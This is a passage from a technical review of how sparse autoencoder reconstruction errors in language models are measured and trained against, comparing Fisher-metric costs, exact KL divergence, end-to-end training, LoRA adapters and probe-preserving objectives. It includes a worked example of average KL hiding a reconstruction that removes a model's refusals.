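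Neither experiment tests a whole reconstruction error. Removing one feature takes one term out of a sum of 32, whereas a reconstruction error combines wrong strengths for many features with everything the dictionary fails to represent. The usual patching test introduces such an error at every token. Testing this directly would take only two or three partial passes per error.

### Why the length of an error matters

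Normalised error is a ratio of squared lengths, which makes SAE errors look smaller than they are. An NMSE of 0.1 means the error is about 32% as long as the activation, if both lengths are root-mean-square averages and the activation is measured from the dataset's mean. An NMSE of 0.01 still means an error 10% as long as the activation. The Gemma 2 2B SAE described at the start had errors nearly 40% as long as the full activations.

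The two-token example, where the gap between the logits is 3h₁ + 0.1h₂, illustrates what can go wrong at such lengths.

| Activation | Probability of the first token | Error δ | Fisher cost | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | (0.2, 0) | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | (1, 0) | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | (2, 0) | 4.5 | 2.31 |
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | (2, 0) | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | (−2, 0) | 0.81 | 2.72 |

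For the error (2, 0) at the origin, the Fisher approximation is almost twice the exact KL. The approximation grows with the square of the error, but once the model is nearly certain of the first token, each further unit of the logit gap adds only about half a unit to the exact KL.

The last two rows show a more worrying problem for comparing reconstructions. A quadratic formula always gives an error and its opposite the same score, but (2, 0) makes a confident prediction slightly more confident, while (−2, 0) reverses it and causes more than 11 times as much KL divergence. The Fisher score is too high for the first error and too low for the second, by a factor of more than three in each case.

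At the final layer, there is an exact formula for the KL from a change Δ of any length:

KL(p‖q) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) ΔᵀH(h_L + tΔ)Δ dt

The formula for KL follows from the exact identity derived earlier, in which KL equals the rise in A (the logarithm of the softmax's denominator) minus the straight-line prediction of that rise. H is the curvature of A, and the formula adds up this curvature along the line from the original final activation to the altered one, with more weight on points near the start. The weights integrate to ½, so if H were constant along the line, the result would be the Fisher cost. For the error (2, 0) at the origin, the variance p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0025 along the line, so the Fisher cost overestimates KL.

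The formula also works for an error at an earlier layer if Δ is the actual change in the final activation. Finding Δ takes a patched run, which already gives the exact KL, so the formula doesn't save computation, but it helps locate the source of a bad prediction. Any difference between ½ΔᵀHΔ and the exact KL comes from the softmax, while a difference between ½ΔᵀHΔ and the Fisher cost comes from the layers in between, whose response to the error differed from the one calculated from their Jacobian.

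Replacing H with G in the integral would not give an exact formula for earlier layers, because the curvature of the intervening layers starts to matter once the prediction has moved. A third-order correction therefore needs one term for the softmax and another for those layers.

### How far can the formula be trusted?

Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the quadratic formula is reliable:

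r = min( r₀, ηm / 2C )

Here η is the largest acceptable ratio of the remainder to the Fisher cost, such as 0.1, and m is the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions under consideration. C is a constant such that the remainder is at most C‖δ‖³ for errors no longer than r₀. For these errors, the Fisher cost is at least ½m‖δ‖², so the ratio is at most 2C‖δ‖/m, which does not exceed η when ‖δ‖ is at most ηm/(2C).

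This guarantee is very cautious because m belongs to the least sensitive direction. By the same argument, an error along a direction with eigenvalue λ could be λ/m times as long, up to r₀. In GPT-2 Small the eigenvalues differ by a factor of tens of millions, so a radius that covers every direction could be far too short to be useful.

Wang and colleagues computed the radius in small synthetic models, where every quantity can be found exactly. Their steering steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius, depending on the model, yet the median cosine similarity between the steering directions and the best possible ones was at least 0.997. The KL predicted by the Fisher metric may therefore still be accurate for errors outside the radius, but these results don't establish that it is, because they only concern the choice of direction.

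How large an error can be before the Fisher approximation becomes inaccurate also depends on how confident the model is. In the two-token example, the approximation at the origin stays within 10% of the exact KL for errors up to about (0.56, 0). At (1, 0), where the first token has a probability of 0.95, it stays within 10% only up to about (−0.10, 0) for errors towards the other token. Errors like these, which make a confident model less sure of its answer, may cause most of the damage that matters in practice.

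The Fisher cost can be accurate even for a long error if the error hardly changes the output. The Gemma SAE's average KL was only 0.10. For an even choice between two tokens, that KL corresponds to a change of about 0.9 in the logit gap, and the quadratic formula overestimates it by only 3%. The formula is less accurate when one token has a probability of 0.95 and the error shifts probability towards the other, giving 0.058 when the exact KL is 0.096. So if the softmax were the only source of inaccuracy, the Fisher cost could still be useful for typical SAE errors. The effect of the intervening layers is harder to predict, especially when an activation sits on a plateau and a longer error crosses its edge.

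### Tests with large changes

The bank-chatbot messages of Cavanagh and colleagues provide the closest thing to a test of the Fisher cost on large changes. Swapping a single token is a large change to its input embedding, and the effect passes through every layer of the model. Each message is compared with its 50 rewordings, and the table gives the average rank correlation between several distances and the measured change in the next-token prediction.

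| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Fisher, at the original message | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher, at the reworded message | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Fisher, average of the two | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Fisher, added up along the straight path | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The measure in the second row is the relevant one for the Fisher cost, because both use only the metric at the original point. In Qwen3-0.6B, this measure did no better than Euclidean distance. In GPT-2 Small it did better, but still much worse than the path length. Of the five rewordings it ranked as most disruptive for each message, an average of 1.39 were actually among the top five in GPT-2 Small and 0.77 in Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

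The metric at the original message predicts poorly because sensitivity changes between that message and the one it is compared with. Halfway between two messages, the Fisher length of the same small step was typically about 1.6 times its average at the two ends in Qwen3-0.6B, and about 4 times in GPT-2 Small. Since the Fisher cost uses squared lengths, it would be roughly 2.5 times as large in Qwen3-0.6B and 16 times as large in GPT-2 Small.

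When Cavanagh and colleagues replaced "you" with "Vous" in the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", Qwen3-0.6B replied entirely in French, the largest change among the 50 rewordings. This edit ranked second by path length, but 26th by the metric at the original message and 32nd by Euclidean distance. More generally, the metric at the original message underestimated the effect of replacing prepositions, pronouns and other function words, which can have little influence under small changes but a lot when swapped for other words.

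The path length is mainly of theoretical interest, since it takes six passes with derivatives to approximate a KL that one ordinary pass measures exactly. Its high correlation confirms that G describes the model correctly at each point along the path. The weak result at the starting point is a warning about long errors, but it may understate how well the metric works for SAEs, because an SAE error in a middle layer passes through fewer layers and has a different direction from a token swap. The test was also unusually hard for Euclidean distance, because the rewordings of a message were all at nearly the same distance from the original.

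Ordinary distances between activations don't predict differences in output especially well at the end of the network either. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) compared the final activations of 1,024 unrelated texts in each of six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between two activations' cosine distance and the KL between their predictions ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a straight-line fit, cosine distance would account for only about 6% to 40% of the variance in KL, even though only a normalisation step and the unembedding separate the activations from the predictions.

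Euclidean distance was also positively associated with KL, but was less consistent than cosine distance in a related test. Mudarisov and colleagues took the tokens that a model considered likely in one text and found other texts where each was the top prediction. In all six models, those texts' activations tended to be further away in cosine distance when the token was less likely. The trend for Euclidean distance was statistically significant in only four. Cosine distance may do better because these activations come from just before the final normalisation, which removes most differences in vector length. These comparisons are between whole contexts, whose activations differ by much more than an SAE error, so they don't directly show how well squared error would rank reconstructions.

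### Does a lower KL mean better performance?

The best evidence on the second link comes from compressed models. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. They measured each version's KL from the original model on Wikipedia text and its scores on benchmarks for coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. The table gives rank correlations between KL and the average benchmark score. A negative correlation means versions with lower KL tended to score higher.

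| Versions compared | Qwen3.6 | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| High KL | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Low KL | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| At least 99% of the original score | −0.07 | −0.23 |

KL appears to predict performance well across all versions, mostly because it identifies the badly damaged ones. But among versions close to the original, the ones people usually choose between, neither correlation was statistically significant. Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 measures, including perplexity, agreement on the most likely token and KL on the model's responses only, and all of them failed in the same way.

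The low-KL result is partly due to how Nikolić and colleagues chose the KL cutoff, since they set it so that the correlation below it would not be significant. The last row avoids this problem by selecting on benchmark scores instead. However, any selection that leaves only similar scores weakens a correlation, because more of the remaining variation is noise. Each group also contains only 16 to 22 versions, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

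Their explanation for the pattern is more useful than the correlations themselves. A compressed model can fail a problem that the original solved, or solve one that the original failed. If V is the number of problems on which the two models differ, f is the fraction of those that the compressed model gets right, and N is the total number of problems, then

compressed score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N

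Suppose the original model solves 700 of 1,000 problems. A compressed model that fails 30 of those but solves 30 that the original failed also scores 70%, although 60 results have changed. If it fails 40 and solves 20 that the original failed, 60 results have still changed, but it scores 68%. To predict the score, KL divergence would have to predict both how many results change and what share of them change from right to wrong.

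In the low-KL group, KL had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed results for Qwen3.6 and 0.55 for Devstral. It correlated only weakly with the fraction of changes that were improvements (−0.14 for Qwen3.6 and −0.41 for Devstral). KL therefore predicted how often the compressed model behaved differently from the original better than it predicted whether the differences helped.

This is a drawback of KL for choosing a compressed model, but mostly an advantage for judging an interpretability reconstruction. A replacement model that solves problems the original couldn't is computing something else, so its higher score would be a sign of unfaithfulness. The relevant measure is the number of changed results, which may not show up in benchmark accuracy at all.

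The evidence is weaker for individual prompts. For five lightly compressed versions of Qwen3.6, the average KL was only 8% to 22% higher on coding problems that the model failed than on problems it solved. When exactly one of two compressed models solved a problem, Nikolić and colleagues guessed that it was the model with the lower KL. The guess was right 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. These tests measure correctness, so they don't show how well KL predicts which answers will change.

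Applying their KL cutoffs to SAEs would be risky, because the models and texts are different, and compression changes weights throughout a model while an SAE changes activations at one layer. If they did apply, running a model on the Gemma SAE might cause the kind of damage that KL does detect, since the SAE's KL of 0.10 is above the cutoffs for both Qwen3.6 (0.064) and Devstral (0.027).

### From probabilities to answers

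A larger KL does not always mean a larger change in behaviour, even for a single token. Suppose the model always outputs its most likely token. If an error changes two probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the output changes, but the KL is only 0.0008. If an error lowers the top token's probability from 0.999 to 0.80, with the rest going to one other token, the output stays the same, but the KL is 0.22, about 270 times larger. The second error would matter if the model instead sampled from these probabilities, since the other token would then appear in about a fifth of the samples.

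For sampled text, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2), where KL is the total over the whole response. A total of 0.02 therefore limits the change in the probability of any behaviour, such as refusing a request, to 10 percentage points. For a response of 100 tokens, that is an average of 0.0002 per token. An average of 0.10 per token gives a total of 10, which puts the limit above 100 percentage points, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything. Most reconstructions will change behaviour much less than the limit allows, but this can't be proved from their KL scores.

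### Averages and rare behaviours

Averaging over ordinary text can also hide changes in rare behaviours, because they have almost no weight in the average. Suppose a model is about to refuse a dangerous request once in every 10,000 tokens. An SAE reconstruction lowers the probability that it begins a refusal from 0.95 to 0.05, with the rest going to a token that begins a helpful answer. The KL at that token is 2.65, but this adds only 0.000265 to the average. An SAE with an average KL of 0.1000 on all other text would score about 0.1003, even though it has removed most of the model's refusals.

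Collecting more text reduces sampling error only slowly. If KL varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over a million tokens has a typical sampling error of 0.0003, which is about as much as losing the refusals changes the average. The 99th percentile wouldn't reveal the change either, because the change affects only one token in 10,000.

The first token of a refusal also matters more than its share of the text suggests, because once a model has begun to help, its later tokens follow from that start. The usual patching test keeps the original text fixed, so it may record one large KL at the start of a refusal and small values after that, since the words already written make the next ones easy to predict. In normal use, the patched model would have written a different answer.

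One remedy is to measure KL on text where the behaviour occurs. Nikolić and colleagues propose scoring only the response tokens, because averaging over prompts dilutes the signal from a model's answers. In their tests, this didn't make KL a better predictor of benchmark scores among good models. Measuring KL on a collection of dangerous requests, where a refusal might begin once every hundred tokens, would still make a lost refusal much easier to detect. The most direct check is to let the patched model write its own responses and count the refusals.

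The same problem affects the dataset averages of G that reduce the computation needed for Fisher weighting. A direction that is important only for refusals would get very little weight in an average over ordinary text, so training with those weights would barely penalize a dictionary for failing to preserve it.

### Faithful reconstructions and useful features

Karvonen and colleagues built *SAEBench* to test whether better scores on the usual metrics lead to more useful SAEs. They trained over 200 SAEs of eight designs and compared them on eight evaluations, including how cleanly the features separate concepts and whether they can be used to remove specific knowledge from a model. Improvements on the usual metrics, such as the trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered, did not reliably lead to better results on the practical tasks.

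Their clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that small subsets of its dictionary can reconstruct the activation on their own. These SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the usual scores but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size.

Changing the error measure can't fully solve the problem of features that are inactive on some of the words they seem to represent. Squared error, the Fisher cost and measured KL depend on an SAE's features only through their combined reconstruction. Suppose one SAE has a feature that is active for every word beginning with S. A second SAE has a similar feature, but it is inactive on "snake" because a separate feature for "snake" already includes the information about the first letter. If both SAEs produce the same reconstruction, they get the same score on all three measures, but anyone using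 the second SAE's feature to find words beginning with S would miss "snake".

*SAEBench* is therefore evidence against treating any fidelity score as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show which fidelity score is best. Training with an output-sensitive metric could still help a dictionary with limited capacity keep the information that the model uses. It's not yet clear whether this produces better features, because dictionaries trained to preserve the output have had mixed results on practical tasks.

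## Are dictionaries better when they are trained on output divergence?

Training a dictionary on output divergence makes it better at preserving a model's predictions, often with fewer active features per token. It doesn't reliably make the features more useful, and some dictionaries trained this way reproduce the output while changing the computation behind it. Fine-tuning briefly on output divergence at the end of ordinary training gives most of the benefit with much less computation.

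### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced end-to-end SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They objected to squared error because a dictionary has a limited number of features, and training on squared error doesn't specifically favor those the model uses. As a dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, which can describe the data in more detail without explaining any more of the model's computation.

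An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one. At each training step, the model runs once as usual and once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and the loss compares the two predictions:

loss = KL between the original and patched predictions + φ‖f‖₁

Here f is the vector of feature strengths and φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The model's own weights stay frozen. The loss has no term that compares the reconstruction with the activation.

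The gradients show what difference this makes. For a small error δ at one token, ignoring errors at other tokens,

gradient of squared error = 2δ

gradient of KL ≈ Gδ

Training on squared error pushes the SAE to shrink every part of the error in proportion to its size, while training on KL pushes it to shrink only the parts that change the output. In the two-token example, where the logit gap was 3h₁ + 0.1h₂, the error (0.1, −3) has no effect on the gap, so its KL gradient is zero and training does not correct it. End-to-end training also stays accurate when errors are large, because it computes the actual KL and its gradient at the reconstruction instead of extrapolating from the original activation.

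Braun and colleagues ran their main experiments on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, just before layer 6, training dictionaries of 46,080 features on about 410 million tokens. With the same number of active features, the end-to-end SAEs raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. The table compares three SAEs that raise the loss by roughly similar amounts.

| SAE | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
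|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The advantage was smaller near the end of the network. At layer 10, an ordinary SAE with 75 active features raised the loss by 0.202, while an end-to-end SAE with 62 raised it by 0.131, about two thirds as much.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Braun and colleagues tested whether more resources would let ordinary SAEs match its results, but neither a dictionary two thirds larger nor twice as much training text made a noticeable difference. However, their ordinary SAEs used the older design, which penalizes feature strength, so the comparison may overstate the advantage over newer designs such as TopK.

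### Matching the later layers

The model's output can stay the same even if the steps that lead to it change. For instance, an end-to-end SAE might learn a direction that triggers a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for another purpose. The final prediction would be right, but anyone tracing the features through the later layers would find a computation that the original model doesn't perform.

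Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second type of end-to-end SAE, the last one in the table, with an extra term in the loss:

downstream loss = β/(L − ℓ) × Σₖ ‖x̂(k) − x(k)‖²

The SAE sits at layer ℓ of a model with L layers, and the sum runs over the layers between the SAE and the output. x(k) is the original activation at layer k, x̂(k) is the activation there after patching, and β sets the weight of the term. The loss still has no term for the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop information that no later layer uses.

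The concern was justified. The plain end-to-end SAE left activations at every later layer much further from the originals than the ordinary SAE did, although both raised the loss equally. With downstream matching, the errors in later layers were almost the same as the ordinary SAE's. This version used about nine more active features per token than the plain one and raised the loss somewhat less.

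Plain end-to-end SAEs were also unstable. When Braun and colleagues trained two from different random starting points, the features were quite different, whereas ordinary SAEs and downstream-matching SAEs learned similar features each time. We should expect this if many dictionaries give nearly the same output, because training on KL alone wouldn't favor one over another. This instability makes it hard to interpret the features of any single plain end-to-end SAE as *the* features of the model.

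Downstream matching reintroduces squared error, though. For a small error δ, the extra term is approximately (β/(L − ℓ)) δᵀ(Σₖ AₖᵀAₖ)δ, where Aₖ is the Jacobian from the SAE's layer to layer k. This weights each direction by how far it moves later activations, even if that movement doesn't affect the output. The term also depends on the coordinates of those later layers, as squared error does. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may encourage the SAE to learn features that matter less to the model's behaviour.

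### Is the comparison fair?

The rise in loss after patching was already a standard test of SAEs, and end-to-end training optimises something very close to it. One objection to this is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so researchers should optimise measures of this directly.

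I think this reply works for claims about the output, since a lower KL on new text means the SAE preserves predictions better, regardless of how it was trained. It works less well for claims about the features. The plain end-to-end SAE did well on its training target but badly on later activations and stability, which is the kind of gap Goodhart's law describes. The better evidence for end-to-end training therefore comes from tests that it didn't optimise.

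One such test is whether the features still make sense to a reader. Braun and colleagues had one language model write an explanation of each feature and another use it to predict where the feature would be active. They scored about 200 features from each SAE this way. They found no difference between ordinary and downstream-matching SAEs with similar numbers of active features. When they compared SAEs with similar rises in loss, the downstream-matching features scored higher at layers 2 and 6 but not at layer 10. The second comparison favours end-to-end training partly because SAEs trained that way reach a given loss with fewer active features. Features in ordinary SAEs also pointed in more similar directions to one another, which suggests that these SAEs more often split one feature into several.

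### A short fine-tune

Karvonen, the first author of *SAEBench*, found a cheaper way to get most of the gain. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, first trains an SAE on squared error as usual. For the last 25 million tokens, a few per cent of a typical training run, the loss becomes

loss = ½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α KL ), where α = squared error / KL

The program recalculates α for every batch so that both terms have the same size. If a batch has a squared error of 200 and a KL of 0.4, α is 500, so each term is 200 and the total loss, which is their average, is still 200. Without this step, a researcher would have to find a suitable weight by trial and error, and the squared error in these experiments ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the KL. Because the total doesn't change, a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training still has about the right strength.

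The fine-tune closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the patched one. Using SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen compared the fine-tuned SAEs with ones trained end-to-end on the same 500 million tokens, with a loss that included squared error at the SAE's own layer. With 40, 80 or 160 active features per token, the fine-tuned SAEs did as well or better and took about half as long to train. With 20, they did worse, and the fine-tune hadn't finished converging. With 160, ordinary training without a fine-tune did about as well as end-to-end training, so the benefit of using KL throughout seems to depend on how tight the limit on active features is.

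The saving can be much larger than half when a researcher trains several dictionaries. An ordinary SAE needs only the activations at its own layer, so the model can stop there, and several SAEs can share one set of saved activations. End-to-end training needs the full output and a backward pass for every SAE. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates up to 48 times as much computation in the language model: a factor of 4 for the extra passes, 2 for running all the layers and 6 for not sharing activations. A program can also shuffle saved activations, whereas end-to-end training has to process the tokens of a text together.

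Keeping squared error in the fine-tuning objective does not appear to worsen the loss on held-out text. A fine-tune on KL alone reached virtually the same loss but had a much higher squared error. If two reconstructions preserve the output equally well, the one closer to the original activation is the safer choice, because the later layers are less likely to compute the output in a different way.

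Karvonen then tried several other corrections, such as a small network or a low-rank linear map that adjusts the reconstruction before it re-enters the model. Each gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE, but adding one after the fine-tune gave almost no further improvement. Even when the changes to each of the SAE's weight matrices were restricted to rank 2, fine-tuning still gave more than half the improvement. So ordinary training seems to leave one fairly simple error that many methods can fix. This would fit with the measurements of G in which a few directions dominated, because correcting the error along those directions would remove a lot of KL. But nobody seems to have checked whether the fine-tune corrects those directions.

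On practical tasks the results were mixed. Karvonen fine-tuned existing SAEs from *SAEBench* on 15 million tokens and repeated the benchmark's tests:

| SAE design | Better after the fine-tune | Worse after the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Finding a concept with one or a few features; changing one fact about an entity without changing others | Removing a misleading association from a classifier |
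| TopK | Removing a misleading association; disrupting one concept's classifier without disrupting others | Changing one fact about an entity without changing others; removing specific knowledge |

For the TopK SAEs these changes were small and inconsistent. Full end-to-end training looked worse, with notably lower scores on several tests despite comparable loss. Karvonen suspects that unshuffled text is part of the reason. Larger batches, which should dilute the similarity between neighbouring tokens, made little difference to the fine-tuned SAEs, but they weren't tested with full end-to-end training. Another possibility is that end-to-end features are closer to what the model uses, and that what the model uses is messier than the benchmark rewards. The benchmark can't distinguish this from the features being worse.

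These results don't directly contradict the interpretability scores that Braun and colleagues reported. Those scores measured whether a short description fits a feature, and they were for a type of SAE that Karvonen didn't train, one that matches later layers.

### Changing the model instead of the dictionary

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the SAE as it is and adjust the language model around it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method for fine-tuning large models cheaply. For each weight matrix W₀, the adapted layer computes

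W₀x + ABx

W₀ stays frozen, and A and B are thin matrices whose product has low rank. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-64 adapter has about 3% as many parameters as W₀. Training minimises the KL divergence between the original model's prediction and that of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

Training adapters on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for a range of published SAEs on Gemma 2 models. On Gemma 2 2B, whose original loss was 2.48, an ordinary TopK SAE with adapters reached a patched loss of 2.57 in about 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, the adapters were faster at first, but end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss. Chen and colleagues note that their end-to-end SAEs may not have fully converged after more than a week, and that a better learning rate might have sped them up.

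The method is particularly useful when several SAEs are in the model at once, because each later SAE receives activations that the earlier ones have distorted. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, adapters reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

The effect of adaptation varied a lot from token to token. Across 15 million tokens of test text, the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. Some of these may not be failures, since an SAE's errors sometimes raise the probability of the right token by accident, and a method that restores the original prediction should undo that. Measuring KL on each token, instead of loss, would separate these cases from real failures.

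A more basic problem is that the researcher may end up explaining the adapted model instead of the original. Suppose an SAE loses the information that a text is in French. The adapted layers might restore the output by learning to infer the language from other features, such as those for French place names. The original layers didn't make that inference, so a description of how the adapted model uses those features would be wrong about the original. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes. They reply that inserting an SAE already changes the model's behaviour, and that the adapters bring it closer to the original. They also found that the adapters moved activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original ones, which is some evidence that the adapted layers aren't performing a completely new computation. Adapting only the next layer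 gave 88% of the improvement from adapting every later layer, so a simple correction may account for most of the improvement.

Fine-tuning the SAE avoids this problem when the goal is to describe an existing model. In Karvonen's comparison, it also reached a slightly lower loss than adapters on all layers and a much lower loss than adapters placed only after the SAE.

### Gradients and Fisher weights

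A cheaper way to include the output would be to use gradients at the original activations, with no need to run the model on each new reconstruction. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, use such gradients to choose which features are active. Where a TopK SAE ranks features by their strengths zᵢ, their "gradient SAE" ranks them by

scoreᵢ = zᵢ ( 1 + β |dᵢ · g| )

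where dᵢ is the feature's direction and g is the gradient of the model's loss. The product zᵢ|dᵢ · g| estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were removed. They set β to 100,000, so the second term dominates unless the gradient along dᵢ is tiny. The training loss is still squared error. Putting gradients into the loss itself, they report, tended to be unstable and expensive.

On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs had about the same squared error as TopK SAEs and raised the model's loss slightly less. With 32 active features, 34% of their dictionary was inactive, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. The improvement in loss is hard to interpret because g depends on the token that actually comes next. If Olmo and colleagues used the same rule during testing, as their definition implies, the gradient SAE's features were selected partly using the correct next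 token, unlike the TopK SAE's. Taking the gradient for a token sampled from the model's prediction would avoid this problem.

A more direct approach would be to train on the Fisher cost itself. With one sampled gradient g saved for each activation, the loss could be

loss = (g · δ)² + c‖δ‖²

where c is a small constant. On average, the gradient of the first term is 2Gδ, which is the push that KL training gives for small errors, apart from a factor of 2. A researcher would run the language model once, save the activations and gradients, shuffle them and train as many dictionaries as needed. The squared-error term is there because the first term ignores errors in directions that don't affect the output locally, and those errors could grow until they do.

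The pullback Fisher loss is accurate only for small errors, and an SAE's errors are large at the start of training, so the loss may be better suited to fine-tuning. A single gradient per token also gives a noisy estimate of G. There seems to be no published comparison of this loss with ordinary squared error or KL, so we don't know how much these problems matter.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* lists dictionary learning among the tasks that its geometric correction improves, but that isn't necessarily evidence for a Fisher-weighted reconstruction error. For example, when an SAE's decoder is trained on squared error, the natural correction to its training steps depends on how often features are active and how often they occur together. This correction can make training more efficient without using any information about the model's output.

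### Preserving what a probe can read

Many researchers use activations to train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something about the text, such as its language or whether a statement is true. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trains SAEs to preserve the predictions of such probes. Like end-to-end training, this method replaces part of the squared error with a measure of what the activations can be used for, but that measure doesn't involve the model's output.

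Let X be a matrix with one activation per row for n tokens, and let y be a list of labels for the same tokens. The probe is a ridge regression, which is a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. Its predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

and λ sets the penalty. Fitting a second probe to the reconstructions X̂ gives different predictions, and the distortion for these labels is

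distortion(y) = ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features but preserve different labels. Suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and nλ = 1. A probe for a label that is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second predicts 0.50 for the first token. Reconstruction A stretches the first activation to (1.5, 0), which raises that prediction to 0.69, a distortion of 0.037, but does not affect a probe for the opposite label. Reconstruction B stretches the second activation to (0, 1.5) instead, so it distorts only the probe for the opposite label, by the same amount. Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25.

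The new training loss adds the average distortion over random labels to the squared error. The squared error is still needed because the distortion is zero for any rotation of the activations. A probe trained on rotated activations makes the same predictions as one trained on the original activations, but the model's later layers were trained on the original coordinates and stay fixed.

The distortion measure also treats large directions differently from squared error. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a reconstruction either keeps a direction completely or drops it. The penalty for dropping a direction with total squared activation s is s under squared error and (s/(s + nλ))² under the distortion measure.

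| Squared activation along the direction (s) | Cost under squared error | Cost under probe distortion, for nλ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.98 |

One enormous direction therefore can't dominate the loss the way it can with squared error. But a direction with very little variance still has little effect on the loss, even if the model's output depends on it heavily, so Deshpande avoids calling the objective a Fisher metric.

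In three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 small, each with about 32 active features per token, the new loss reduced the probe distortion by 10.6% to 11.4%, and the squared error was slightly lower. Of the random labels tested, 67% to 69% had clearly less distortion with the new SAEs, 9% to 10% had clearly more, and the difference for the rest was too small to count. The extra term made each SAE training step on saved activations about 21% slower but required no further passes through the language model.

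Deshpande then inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2 and measured the effect on its predictions. On ordinary web text, average KL fell by 1.0%, 2.6% and 2.2% in the three pairs, while the test was only meant to check that it didn't get more than 1% worse. But the new SAEs did worse on a name-identification task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" and has to prefer "Anna" to "Ben". Accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAEs, and the drop was statistically clear in all three pairs.

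The same reconstructions were better for newly trained probes and slightly better by average KL, but worse at one specific behaviour. Average KL, measured over ordinary text, did not reflect this drop. It is a small drop from one layer of one small model, but a researcher studying how GPT-2 picks the right name would have chosen the wrong SAE by relying on average KL.

The features also did not become better at isolating concepts. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five features did slightly worse with the new SAE. A researcher who knows in advance which labels matter can give them more weight in the training loss. On an artificial dataset, this reduced distortion for the chosen type of label by 25% without visibly raising squared error, but Deshpande hasn't tested it on labels from real text.

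### Reconstructions that improve the model

*ScopeSAE* describes a dictionary whose reconstructions make the model better at predicting text. Most SAEs are trained at one layer. ScopeSAE chooses a layer separately for each token, using the score

score of layer ℓ = h(ℓ) · ∇ ln p(y)

where y is the next token and the gradient is taken at layer ℓ. The score estimates how much the activation at that layer contributes to the probability of y. The SAE then learns, by ordinary normalised squared error, to reconstruct the activations from the highest-scoring layers. Gradients decide what it trains on but aren't part of its loss.

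With 64 active features in Llama 3.2 1B, inserting ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20, while inserting an ordinary TopK SAE's raised it by 0.10. But ScopeSAE had a higher KL divergence from the original model (495 against 109, in the paper's units) and a higher normalised error (0.24 against 0.13).

Using the true next token to choose the layer could leak the answer, so the researchers ran a control with the model's own top prediction as y. The loss still fell by 0.21. They conclude that the SAE removes parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction, which sharpens what the model was already going to predict. On this reading, the high KL reflects better predictions rather than a poor reconstruction.

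The evidence for sharpening is good. The reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.44 on tokens where the model's top prediction was right and raised it by 0.14 on tokens where it was wrong. Compared with the original activations, they also had a larger component along the gradient that favours the next token, by a median of 28%, and a smaller component in the other directions. The rule for choosing the layer probably contributes, since it picks the layer where the activation already pushes hardest towards y. It isn't enough by itself, because using the same rule to choose between ordinary SAEs trained at single layers raised the loss by 0.08.

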